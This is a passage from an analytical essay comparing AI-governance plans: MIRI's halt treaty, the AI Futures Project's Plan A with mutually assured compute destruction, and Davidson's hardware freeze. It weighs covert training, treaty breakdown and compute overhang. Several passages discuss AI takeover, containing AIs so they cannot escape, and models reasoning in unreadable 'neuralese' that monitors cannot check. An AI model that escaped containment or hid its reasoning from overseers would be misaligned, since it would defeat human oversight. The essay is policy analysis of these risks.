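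MIRI's ranking of the threats depends on leaders staying afraid of superintelligence. A new government might decide that its predecessor had exaggerated the danger, and it would inherit every chip the treaty had let the country keep. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of a rival's covert project succeeding and the risk of leaving the agreement to build a superintelligence themselves. Fear of covert training could therefore cause an overt withdrawal, even if no covert project existed.

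### States that never join or that leave

The treaty would restrain a state outside it mainly by denying it chips. Members would not sell that state AI chips or the machines to make them, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. If China joined along with the United States and its allies, the coalition would control almost every step of advanced chipmaking. Taiwan's status makes it hard for it to sign, but it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

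MIRI would also offer states reasons to join. Members could use the coalition's monitored data centres for permitted work, and poorer members would get technical help and funding for part of their costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services. Members would have to forbid their citizens and companies from assisting banned research anywhere, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

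A reader asked MIRI how the plan would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligence. MIRI answered that members would crack down on chip smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills, though some of them might defect. This is fairly convincing while a dangerous model takes thousands of chips and a team of experts. It would be much less convincing once algorithms have improved for several years, which is another reason the plan depends on the research ban.

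A member leaving the treaty would have to give up its chip clusters first, but a state in a hurry could ignore that rule. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with chips might be able to build a superintelligence before others could stop it. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and the threat of force to deal with the danger.

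They also mention stronger safeguards that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. Members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew. Negotiators who thought overt withdrawal was the greater danger would want at least one of these in the treaty.

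### How long the plan would work

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but could become less effective as AI advances. They first made this claim in November 2025 and kept it in the version published in 2026.

One of their concerns is inference scaling, in which developers improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, instead of when they train it. A model trained with a permitted amount of computation might then become dangerous when someone runs it with more. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that this shift could derail the regulation of AI by training thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, examined what the shift means for the draft's limits. A treaty drafted today would need to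 limit the computation used to run the most capable models, which the draft does not do.

### Lost benefits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the plan the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher compares the plan's scale with that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion when Scher spoke in August 2025.

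They reply that people would keep the AI they already have, along with new systems for specific purposes, and that the alternative is much worse. This is a good reply for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%. But someone who thinks it is 0.01%, and expects advanced AI to cure major diseases, could reasonably reject the treaty even if it worked perfectly.

### Whether China would cheat

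Another common objection is that China would sign the treaty and then start a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country, so the project would have a good supply of chips that don't appear in official sales records.

MIRI answers that the plan does not rely on trust. It says the United States would run its own intelligence effort alongside the treaty's inspectors, and that frightened governments would spend billions on better checks if the existing ones proved too weak. MIRI has also compiled Chinese statements, dating from 2017 onward, that signal a willingness to engage on AI governance. They suggest that China might negotiate, but they are poor evidence that it would comply.

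Scher is less confident about the details. He thinks small data centres and the research ban would be the hardest to verify, and he worries that the United States and China might each set some chips aside before inspectors arrived. The draft starts with voluntary disclosures and builds up to binding limits. This gradual rollout is easier for governments to accept, but it could make the problem worse by giving them more time to hide chips.

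A few years into a halt, governments might also have little idea of what a secret project could achieve. To find out, MIRI considers letting the coalition run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as a secret project might have. But if the shadow project succeeded, the coalition would have built the kind of AI it exists to prevent. MIRI has not taken a firm position.

### When the halt would end

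The draft has no end date, but the council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and the world had strong controls on misuse. A closely monitored international project could then go ahead.

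Critics say the treaty has no exit plan. The conditions for relaxing its rules are vague, and both the United States and China would have to consent. If one of them thought the conditions had been met and the other disagreed, the first could only wait or withdraw. Scher and colleagues say only that the exact details remain open to debate. Leaving the technical tests open is reasonable, since later governments should know more about alignment. But negotiators could agree in advance on who would judge those tests and what would happen if the two countries disagreed.

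A long halt also gives members more time to leave. If there is a 2% chance each year that the United States or China withdraws, the chance of losing at least one of them is about 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. In June 2026 Anthropic supported having the option to "slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, a much smaller commitment than a halt that could last decades.

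Some critics would rather use the time to build somewhat more capable AI under close supervision and have it help with alignment research. They argue that a halt would deprive researchers of their best assistants and of the systems they most need to study. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI capable of solving the hard problems might already be too dangerous to use, and that weaker ones might not solve them quickly enough. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI can be capable enough to do this research and still weak enough to control. If it can, a long halt would delay the alignment research needed to end the halt.

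## The case for building more compute under joint monitoring

The most detailed plan for using a slowdown to build better AI under supervision is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published on 9 July 2026. It takes the form of a year-by-year story from the present to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan to governments but does not predict that they will follow it. In the story, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, companies would have built it in 2030.

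Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director and a former OpenAI researcher, defends this format in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* (2026). He thinks many plans for AI prove unworkable once someone traces in detail what would happen if governments followed them. He and his co-authors put the chance that governments adopt something like their own Plan A at only 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with him, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

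Like MIRI, the group wants to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control. But it expects any deal to be fragile, so it wants governments to get as much safety research done as they can in the years they have, and to make sure a collapse does not leave the world in more danger than before.

### How the deal would work

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) outlines the deal. It is by Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing. As in MIRI's draft, the two countries first take joint control of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that both sides can audit. The group thinks the countries could account for about 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. It would cost a few billion dollars at first, and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

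MIRI's proposal would keep AI roughly as capable as it is now. Under Plan A, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it together as safety research allows. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models below the ceiling. The governments stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human experts. Companies then run huge numbers of these AIs on the alignment problem, inside data centres designed to stop them from escaping. If the problem is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue.

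The deal also requires what the group calls total research transparency. Companies would publish their model designs, their training methods and running logs of what their research data centres are doing. They would keep the trained models secret and customers' conversations private. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could wait for the auditors to leave or pass off a dangerous experiment as alignment research. If the logs were public, rival companies would have the expertise and the motive to notice either tactic.

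There would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, watch what the others allowed and complain if it saw something alarming.

### Why the plan favours chips over algorithms

Developers can improve AI by finding better algorithms or by using more compute. Under Plan A, governments would slow algorithmic progress and let the number of chips grow, mainly because covert projects can get leaked algorithms but not leaked chips. Under total research transparency, a covert project could read about a new training method the day it was published.

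In the scenario, a Chinese covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while lawful AI research has about 100 million, according to the AI Futures Project's replies to readers. Lawful research therefore has 200 times as much compute. Suppose the governments want progress equal to a tenfold increase in compute. If they get it from better algorithms and the covert project copies them, its 500,000 H100e do the work of 5 million, and the ratio is still 200. If they instead expand the lawful chip stock tenfold, to 1 billion H100e, the ratio rises to 2,000 and the covert project is no more capable than before.

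Real progress would come partly from algorithms and data and partly from training compute. One of the authors assumes an even split, and has guessed how much would leak under three levels of secrecy.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated researchers who release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
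| Isolated researchers who release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The 38% figure is based on the assumption that two-thirds of the progress in algorithms and data would leak, but only a tenth of the progress from training compute, because a spy could get that only by stealing a trained model. If four-fifths of progress came from compute, the same assumptions would give about 21%. So if companies publish more openly, the plan depends more on getting its progress from compute.

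Extra compute would also make safer methods more practical. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in written words, which people and other AIs can check for signs of bad intentions. Companies may find it more efficient to let models reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read. Suppose readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute for the same results. With a fixed number of chips, companies would struggle to make up the difference and would press governments to drop any rule requiring it. If the stock of chips were growing quickly, they could meet this extra requirement, known as a safety tax, and be back where they started within a year or two.

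Kokotajlo gives two further reasons. He suspects that changing how AIs work is more likely to make them misaligned than making the same kind of AI larger is. He also points out that governments can destroy a data centre but cannot erase knowledge of an algorithm.

The weak point of this reasoning is that it requires someone to slow algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and every improvement leaked to the covert project, its 500,000 H100e would after five years be as useful as about 120 million were at the start, which is more than all lawful AI research had when the deal began. At half that rate of progress, it would take ten years. Plan A needs about a decade, so a lot depends on whether regulators can at least halve the rate.

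The authors expect transparency to help, because a company that must publish its discoveries has less to gain from making them. But one of them has conceded, according to a reader who interviewed him, that slowing progress will depend mostly on regulation. Another reader doubts that regulation can do this, and imagines how it might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use. American officials, busy with complaints about bias and about a data centre harming fish, take months to notice that the method also makes models smarter and possibly more deceptive. By then everyone has copied it. This reader thinks regulation could slow progress at most twofold, and would rather control chips because they are physical objects.

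A breakthrough could also come from a small team with few chips. Plan A would not stop that team from publishing, so every covert project would have the method at once. The authors consider such a breakthrough unlikely, because sudden leaps that work with little compute have been rare and people have tried for years to copy the brain's design without success. That is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about a world with millions of expert-level AIs, even if the rules restrict what they may work on.

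### Why the authors worry more about breakdown

The authors estimate that a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within its first ten years. They put the chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones at about 20%. This includes cases in which the covert project is only on course to win and the lawful projects have to rush to stay ahead.

These numbers are individual team members' judgments, because there is no experience of AI treaties to base them on. One author made the estimate of breakdown. A second estimated how many chips China could divert to a well-run secret project, with a median of 0.5% of the world's compute. A third combined this with everything else they believed about the plan and arrived at 20%. The team does not fully agree, and one member has also put the chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected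 before 2040 at around 10%. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, the scenario's lead author says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain (Larsen, 2026).

The author who gives the 20% figure also thinks a successful covert project would be about 1.3 times as bad as a breakdown. If a breakdown counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.5 from breakdown and 0.26 from covert projects. Covert training would be the greater danger only if its probability were close to 40%, or if a breakdown were much less likely than the authors think.

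Alexander looks to arms control for precedents. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. These cases show that agreements between rivals often fail, but two examples are too few to establish whether the chance of failure is 30% or 70%.

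A 50% chance that a treaty ends within ten years is equivalent to about 6.7% each year. At that rate, a thirty-year halt, which MIRI thinks might be necessary, would have only a one in eight chance of lasting. This is the paper's main objection to a shutdown. MIRI could reply that the rate would be lower for a treaty between leaders who feared superintelligence, and that a deal under which AI keeps getting more powerful gives members more reason to leave each year.

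The estimate for covert projects depends on how much a shortage of chips slows them down. Larsen's best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8. If the same relationship held down to a 200th of the compute, an explosion that took the lawful projects one year would take a covert one about 60 years, or between 18 and 120 using the ends of Larsen's range. The group calculates that leaked algorithms would shorten this to somewhat more than a decade.

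Some people think a secret project could succeed much faster. Kokotajlo argues that if 100,000 hidden chips could produce a superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have. Anyone who fears small covert projects should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument for some kind of deal, but it does not show that Plan A is better than a shutdown, since a person with those beliefs would also object to companies publishing their algorithms.

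The authors also think a covert project would matter less under Plan A than under MIRI's plan. If lawful AI had not advanced for ten years, a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage. Under Plan A, it would face lawful AIs that were already very capable, and governments could let those advance faster if they suspected a rival was catching up. One reader drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a secret superintelligence would have plenty to take over in a world full of robots and giant data centres. Without them, it would first have to build an industry, which satellites would detect.

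### How each side could destroy the other's chips

Kokotajlo uses an example to explain why a plan that lets compute grow also needs a way to get rid of it. In the example, the leading companies are a year away from superintelligence when the deal stops them in 2029. By 2033 the world has many more chips, and if the deal collapsed, the remaining year of work might take a month. The plan addresses this compute overhang with mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. That would put both roughly back where they were when they signed.

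One way to do this is to make chips depend on foreign approval, an idea that MIRI mentions but leaves out of its draft. Every new American chip would need regular codes from China to keep working, and every new Chinese chip would need them from the United States. If either government stopped sending codes, the other's new chips would shut down without anyone getting hurt. As with other restrictions built into chips, a country might secretly find a way around the codes.

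The other way, which is harder to cheat, is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and for China to build its own in Canada. American forces could not realistically defend a site in Mongolia against China. If Chinese troops came to seize it, the American staff would wreck the chips before leaving so that China could not use them. Chinese staff would do the same in Canada if American troops came. Both countries would lose their new compute, but neither would have attacked the other's territory. If China instead had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, it could start a third world war.

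The proposed sites are deliberately close to the rival. If the data centres were farther away, the two countries might fight over them, one side might seize and defend its own, or both might decide that destroying them was too much trouble. Kokotajlo recommends using the codes and the foreign sites together. Some politicians would distrust a technical switch, and others would refuse to put their country's most valuable machines next to its main rival.

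Each country would also keep a reserve stock of compute, called "cold storage", that would survive a collapse of the deal. These reserves would be smaller and less frightening than the full stock, and would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal. A deal signed at the end of 2025, when the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million, might have set reserves of 7 million and 1 million. If the deal later collapsed, the two countries would be left with the old ratio of seven to one, however many chips they had added in the meantime.

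Over time, the reserves could also include models built with expensive safety methods, and large numbers of chips hardwired to run only those models. Businesses could then keep some AI services after a collapse. This would make the threat of destruction more believable, because carrying it out would do less damage to the country that made the threat. It would also make destruction more tempting in a lesser dispute.

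Kokotajlo wants destroying a rival's chips to be very damaging for the government that does it. That government would expect to lose its own chips, so it would not attack over a tariff. But he thinks it would accept the loss to stop an intelligence explosion that it expected to end its independence. A government might also attack if another country switched off the monitoring, or during an unrelated war over Taiwan. He admits that a government might decide the damage to its own economy was too great and do nothing.

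Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a forerunner of this idea, mutual assured AI malfunction, in 2025. They argued that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. The main difference is that under Plan A the two countries would agree to put their data centres where they would be easy to sabotage. Hendrycks complained that Plan A did not credit the earlier proposal, and the AI Futures Project agreed to add a citation.

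### Whether the threat would make the deal safer

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that easy targets can make a crisis worse. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some missiles would survive a first strike, so neither side has to fire early. A data centre in Mongolia would not survive one, so a government that expected to lose its chips might seize or sabotage the other side's first, or destroy them because of a false alarm. Reserve stocks reduce this danger somewhat, since both countries would end up with the agreed proportions whoever moved first, but only if the reserves are safe from attack. Even then, a government that has just lost a large part of its economy may escalate further.

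Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), points out that a country could use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips. An unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason. The sign of a dangerous AI project might also be a disagreement among experts, rather than something as clear as a missile launch on radar. Leaders on both sides would know these risks and might refuse to sign.

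Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land rather than as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, another country will accept. Hosts could receive money, access to what the data centres are doing and perhaps a share in them. They would also gain some power over the deal, because they could destroy the chips. He regards this as a matter for negotiation, but that power would let a third country set off a crisis between the two largest powers.

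A reader noted that Mongolia has only about 2 gigawatts of electricity capacity. At the H100's efficiency, 100 million H100e would need about 100 gigawatts, and even much more efficient chips would need far more than Mongolia has. The group answers that data centres on this scale will need new power stations wherever they go, so companies might as well build those in Mongolia too. That is true, but building them would take time, and the chips could not run until the power was available.

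### How the two countries would settle a dispute

The most serious objection to the deal is that it has no procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AIs that keep learning while they work. Such AIs would be very valuable, but they would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators want to allow them and American regulators want to ban them. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, and those with more bargaining power have more say.

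*Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this leaves out the main purpose of an international agreement. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a process for settling disputes so that the stronger country doesn't just get its way. Under Plan A, two governments would give each other the power to wreck a growing part of their economies, with no process for resolving a disagreement before one of them used that power. The critique doubts that this gap is an accident, because any voting rule that satisfied Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

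One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that public research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise their way through each dispute. The critic answered that leaders would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from their greatest rival, and that the lack of rules would make them less willing to accept that trade.

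The author is probably right that an unstructured deal would be better than an open race, but that does not help if nobody signs it. Part of the gap looks easy to fill. The two countries could agree that when either objects to a training method, companies everywhere stop using it for 90 days while a joint panel studies the evidence. They could adopt this rule without agreeing on which objections are right. Either country could abuse it by objecting to everything, so negotiators would need to limit how many objections each can make a year.

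Regulators could follow a good procedure and still make bad decisions. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that they will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. He says people who are very afraid of such mistakes should support a shutdown instead.

### Whether China would sign, and who could read the data

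The scenario assumes that China would want a deal because it was losing the race. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months, notes that China is ahead in robots, batteries and electricity, and doubts that Chinese leaders would accept such an intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat they did not expect. The scenario's authors reply that if China were catching up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both arguments may be right at different times, but the two countries must want the deal at the same time. The reserve stocks could be an obstacle, because a ratio of seven to one would make the American advantage part of the agreement.

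The plan also raises privacy concerns, because governments would get physical access to the data passing through most AI data centres to check that nobody was training forbidden models. It would allow guaranteed private use on only 100,000 H100e worldwide, and a weaker, probabilistic form of privacy on another 100 million. It would also ban the release of more advanced models that people could run on their own machines. If most of the economy ran on AI, a government that dropped the privacy rules could see almost everything. The plan's proponents say it would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without the ban, and they think the alternatives other than a shutdown would be worse for privacy. But the threat of destruction deters a government only from breaking rules that the other government cares about, and neither is likely to risk its own data centres to protect the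 privacy of the other's citizens.

Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the United States and China reach a deal. He told Lawfare that the United States should regulate its own companies first, since much of the American public already wants this and China would be more likely to join a system that already existed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he suggested requiring AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that research and training now take about half, and that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. He argues that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

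## The case for freezing hardware while software advances slowly

Plan A would let the world build a great deal of compute and rely on governments to destroy most of it if the deal collapsed. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI, doubts that governments would go through with it. In July 2026 he proposed that governments instead start by stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories, while AI improves slowly through better software.

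His proposal mainly defends against overt withdrawal, since a state that left the treaty would have fewer chips to race with. But it increases the risk from covert training, because algorithms leak more easily than chips.

### What builds up during a pause

In the Plan A scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder" because it builds up while the deal holds back an intelligence explosion, and would fuel one if the deal collapsed. He estimates that an explosion after a collapse in 2033 would run 25 times faster than one in 2030.

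More compute would also let more projects start an explosion. If that takes 5 million H100e, probably only a handful of companies have enough at the end of 2026. If everyone's stock grew tenfold, any owner with 500,000 today would have enough. If each capable project had a 1% chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 3% with three projects and 26% with thirty.

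Algorithms pile up too, because companies would publish even the methods that governments later banned. After a few years there might be a long public list of banned methods that work, and a defector could adopt all of them almost at once. If it had 100 times as much compute as before the deal, and the banned methods made each chip ten times as productive, its effective compute would be 1,000 times what it was before the deal.

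Davidson thinks this makes a collapse more likely and more dangerous. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that merely suspected its rival of running one might feel it had to move first.

### Whether an explosion needs more chips

How much the extra compute matters depends on what would have happened without a deal. Someone who is 99% sure that an ordinary intelligence explosion would kill everyone has little to lose if it runs a hundred times faster. But someone might put the risk of extinction at 10% because they expect a compute shortage to prevent any explosion. Davidson points out that, on this view, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

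Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* asks whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that better software means more research. Let r be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. In a simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes

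2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress accelerates without a single new chip. If r is 0.8, each takes 19% more time and progress gradually slows. A hardware freeze would therefore prevent an explosion if r is below 1. If r is above 1, a freeze could only slow the explosion down.

There is some evidence that software progress depends on new hardware. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in hours of human work, that it can complete half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines these trends with a model in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. In this model, if compute grew half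 as fast, time horizons would too.

Taken literally, this means a complete freeze would eventually stop AI progress. But Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that a software-driven explosion can't happen. Compute also grew throughout the period they studied, so their data are weak evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

### How the alternative would work

Davidson would ban new data centres and new chip factories, but he does not say what should happen to existing factories. If they kept producing at the 2026 rate of about 33 million H100e a year, the world's stock would roughly triple by the end of 2029. To freeze the stock, negotiators would have to limit production to replacing chips that wear out.

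With hardware frozen, governments would let AI capability rise slowly through better algorithms. The main drawback is that AI systems might become harder to check. Companies with a fixed number of chips would have more reason to replace readable reasoning with unreadable streams of numbers, which researchers call neuralese.

Davidson takes this drawback seriously, but he thinks people will have to learn to make neuralese safe eventually. Otherwise the world would have to ban a valuable technique forever, which is another kind of overhang. Under Plan A, people would use extra compute to build a very capable AI with readable reasoning and hand the problem over to it. Under his alternative, they would work on it themselves with help from a weaker AI, but they could go more slowly and stop when something went wrong, because others would be less likely to race ahead.

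Governments would still have to control how fast algorithms improved, which is also the weak point of Plan A. One reader of Forethought's newsletter thinks Davidson's version is worse in this respect. Chips are fairly easy to govern, but a new method that let AI learn from far less data could appear without warning, and officials would have to argue about which research was safe. Such a breakthrough would do less damage, though, if the world had fewer chips to run it on.

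### Keeping algorithms away from covert projects

In the earlier example from Plan A, a tenfold expansion of lawful compute raised the lawful advantage over a covert project with 500,000 H100e from 200-fold to 2,000-fold. If lawful projects got the same gain from algorithms instead, their advantage would depend on how much of the gain the covert project could copy. In the table, half of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2, since two such gains multiply to ten.

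| Share of the tenfold gain that the covert project copies | What its 500,000 H100e are then worth | Lawful advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 million | 200 |
| Half | 1.6 million | 630 |
| A tenth | 630,000 | 1,600 |
| None | 500,000 | 2,000 |

If governments could stop nine-tenths of the gain from leaking, improving software would be almost as safe against covert projects as adding chips. Davidson suggests three ways to reduce leaks. Companies could improve their security. Governments could strongly favour algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute. Engineers could design software and chips together so that the best software ran very inefficiently on anyone else's hardware.

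Better security conflicts with total research transparency, so the public would learn less about what companies were doing. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That dependence would be a better defence against someone with 60,000 chips in a smelter than against a project with 500,000 H100e, which could probably use most of the methods that leading companies use today.

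Designing software and chips together works best if lawful data centres have chips that covert projects cannot get. After a freeze, both might be using the same Nvidia models. Governments could avoid this by having factories make the replacement chips to a new design, but those chips would take years to become a large part of the stock.

### Why Davidson would start with software

Davidson is not sure which approach is safer. He would start by freezing hardware and advancing software slowly, because a hardware freeze is easier to reverse than a buildout and governments will learn more as they go. For example, they might learn whether they can eliminate covert projects, keep algorithms from leaking, or destroy a defector's data centres in time.

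A hardware freeze would be easier to reverse than a hardware expansion. If governments freeze hardware in 2029 and conclude three years later that they cannot trust models that reason in neuralese, they can allow more data centres, and companies will be glad to build them. If they instead expand hardware and later discover that a defector could evade the monitoring, they would have to persuade companies and voters to give up data centres and factories worth trillions of dollars. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, which threatened only some of its sales.

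This is a strong argument against building chips first, but it leaves out Kokotajlo's point that governments cannot erase knowledge of an algorithm. If software improved for three years and the methods leaked, covert projects would keep them even if governments then switched to adding hardware. So the argument is strongest if software advances very slowly or if governments protect well against leaks from the start.

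Switching to hardware would also take time. Builders can finish a large data centre in months, but a chip factory takes years. If a covert project were catching up, governments might not have long enough to restore their lead by making more chips.

### What a freeze would mean for China

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China too much. In the scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Both countries would also have the same published algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China's industrial strength might let it win the race, which he fears would lead to a single global dictator. He does not consider the objection decisive, because he thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would raise the risk of a global dictatorship.

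A hardware freeze would preserve most of the American lead in compute. That would make the freeze easier for the United States to accept and harder for China, particularly if China had to stop building chip factories while the United States kept access to Taiwan's. China might agree if it feared falling even further behind, but Davidson does not explain how to persuade it.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

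The AI Futures Project accepts much of the criticism and calls it constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that after a collapse, states might race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had, but his answer is still mutually assured compute destruction.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, concedes that the extra compute could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown would. The co-author still prefers to build it, along with the means to destroy it, and estimates the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown.

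These numbers are not a fair test of Davidson's proposal. The 95% is for a version of Plan A that goes well, although the same co-author accepts the group's 50% estimate for a breakdown. The slowdown in the comparison also makes no exception for safety research, on the assumption that regulators cannot tell it apart from work on more capable AI. Under Davidson's plan, governments could set aside part of the existing compute for safety research if they could tell the two apart.

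Larsen is more open to the idea. The day after the scenario came out, he suggested writing another version in which governments limit AI mainly by limiting compute. He thought this approach could address Davidson's concern and might be easier to enforce. He also said that if regulators could not slow algorithmic progress, they might have to limit overall compute instead.

Someone who worked on *AI 2040* for many months prefers a plan in which governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips. Algorithms would keep improving, but much more slowly, because researchers would have less compute. This person thinks the restrictions alone could in many cases provide an extra 15 to 30 years. Another participant in the discussion considers it one of about five plans that can compete with the published one. The two groups are therefore closer than their proposals suggest, and they disagree mainly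 about whether governments could be trusted to destroy compute once they had it.

### Other reasons to limit hardware

Some people would limit hardware even if they weren't worried about a treaty collapsing. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* objects to the choice people often present between letting dangerous AI spread, even to terrorists, and letting governments spy on everyone who uses it. It argues that getting rid of the compute would avoid both.

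A chip factory is also much harder to hide than a training run. A leading-edge factory costs more than $20 billion, takes years to build and depends on machines from ASML. A limit on chips also affects every developer, including those that ignore rules written for the leading companies. Freely available models have trailed the best ones by between three and fifteen months, so restraining only the leaders would not hold back the rest for long.

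A freeze would also make inspection easier. To rule out a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e, inspectors would have to account for 99% of the chips in a world with 50 million H100e, but 99.95% in a world with 1 billion. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* acknowledges that inspectors need to be more accurate as the stock grows. The problem is less serious than the percentages suggest, because inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Most missing chips would probably be ones sold before the treaty.

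A hardware freeze would also hurt weather forecasters, hospitals and scientists, who use the same chips as AI companies. They could keep the chips they had, but they would have to compete for a fixed supply as demand grew.

### The older dispute over hardware overhang

The idea that spare compute could make AI progress dangerously fast is older than any of these plans. *Hardware overhang*, an entry on the website of the research group AI Impacts, uses the term for large amounts of hardware that people could divert to powerful AI as soon as someone developed the software. By 2023, some people were arguing against any pause because they feared that if it stopped training but not chip production, companies would quickly make up the lost ground when it ended.

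AI Impacts' 2023 *Cruxes for overhang* examined whether companies would catch up after a pause. Suppose the largest training run normally grows fivefold a year and governments cap it for two years. When the cap ends, the largest run would jump 25-fold if companies caught up completely, but they would remain two years behind if they only returned to their old rate of growth. AI Impacts expected a result between these two, partly because companies learn from each training run how to do a larger one. A pause would also deprive them of the revenue, investment and recruits that better models attract.

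Good precedents are scarce. The closest may be the land speed record, which rose very little between 1939 and 1963. The Second World War diverted factories to other work, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put jet engines in cars, the record climbed rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

Governments also tend to replace bans with other restrictions instead of lifting them completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and had to follow strict guidelines when they resumed. An AI pause might reduce demand for AI chips and give manufacturers less reason to improve them. A reader of AI Impacts' blog replied that compute might be the main constraint on AI, and that it would keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development paused.

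The sceptics' arguments are weaker against Davidson than they were against the critics of a pause in 2023. A treaty can collapse suddenly, with no guidelines to take its place. Under Plan A, the number of chips would keep growing because governments wanted it to, and developers would keep gaining experience with larger models. AI systems also do much more research now, so a defector with extra chips would have more AI researchers as well as larger training runs. AI Impacts noted in 2023 that policies that make compute more expensive do not create an overhang as a cap on training can, and a freeze on chip production is one of those policies.

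## How much forbidden training could be hidden

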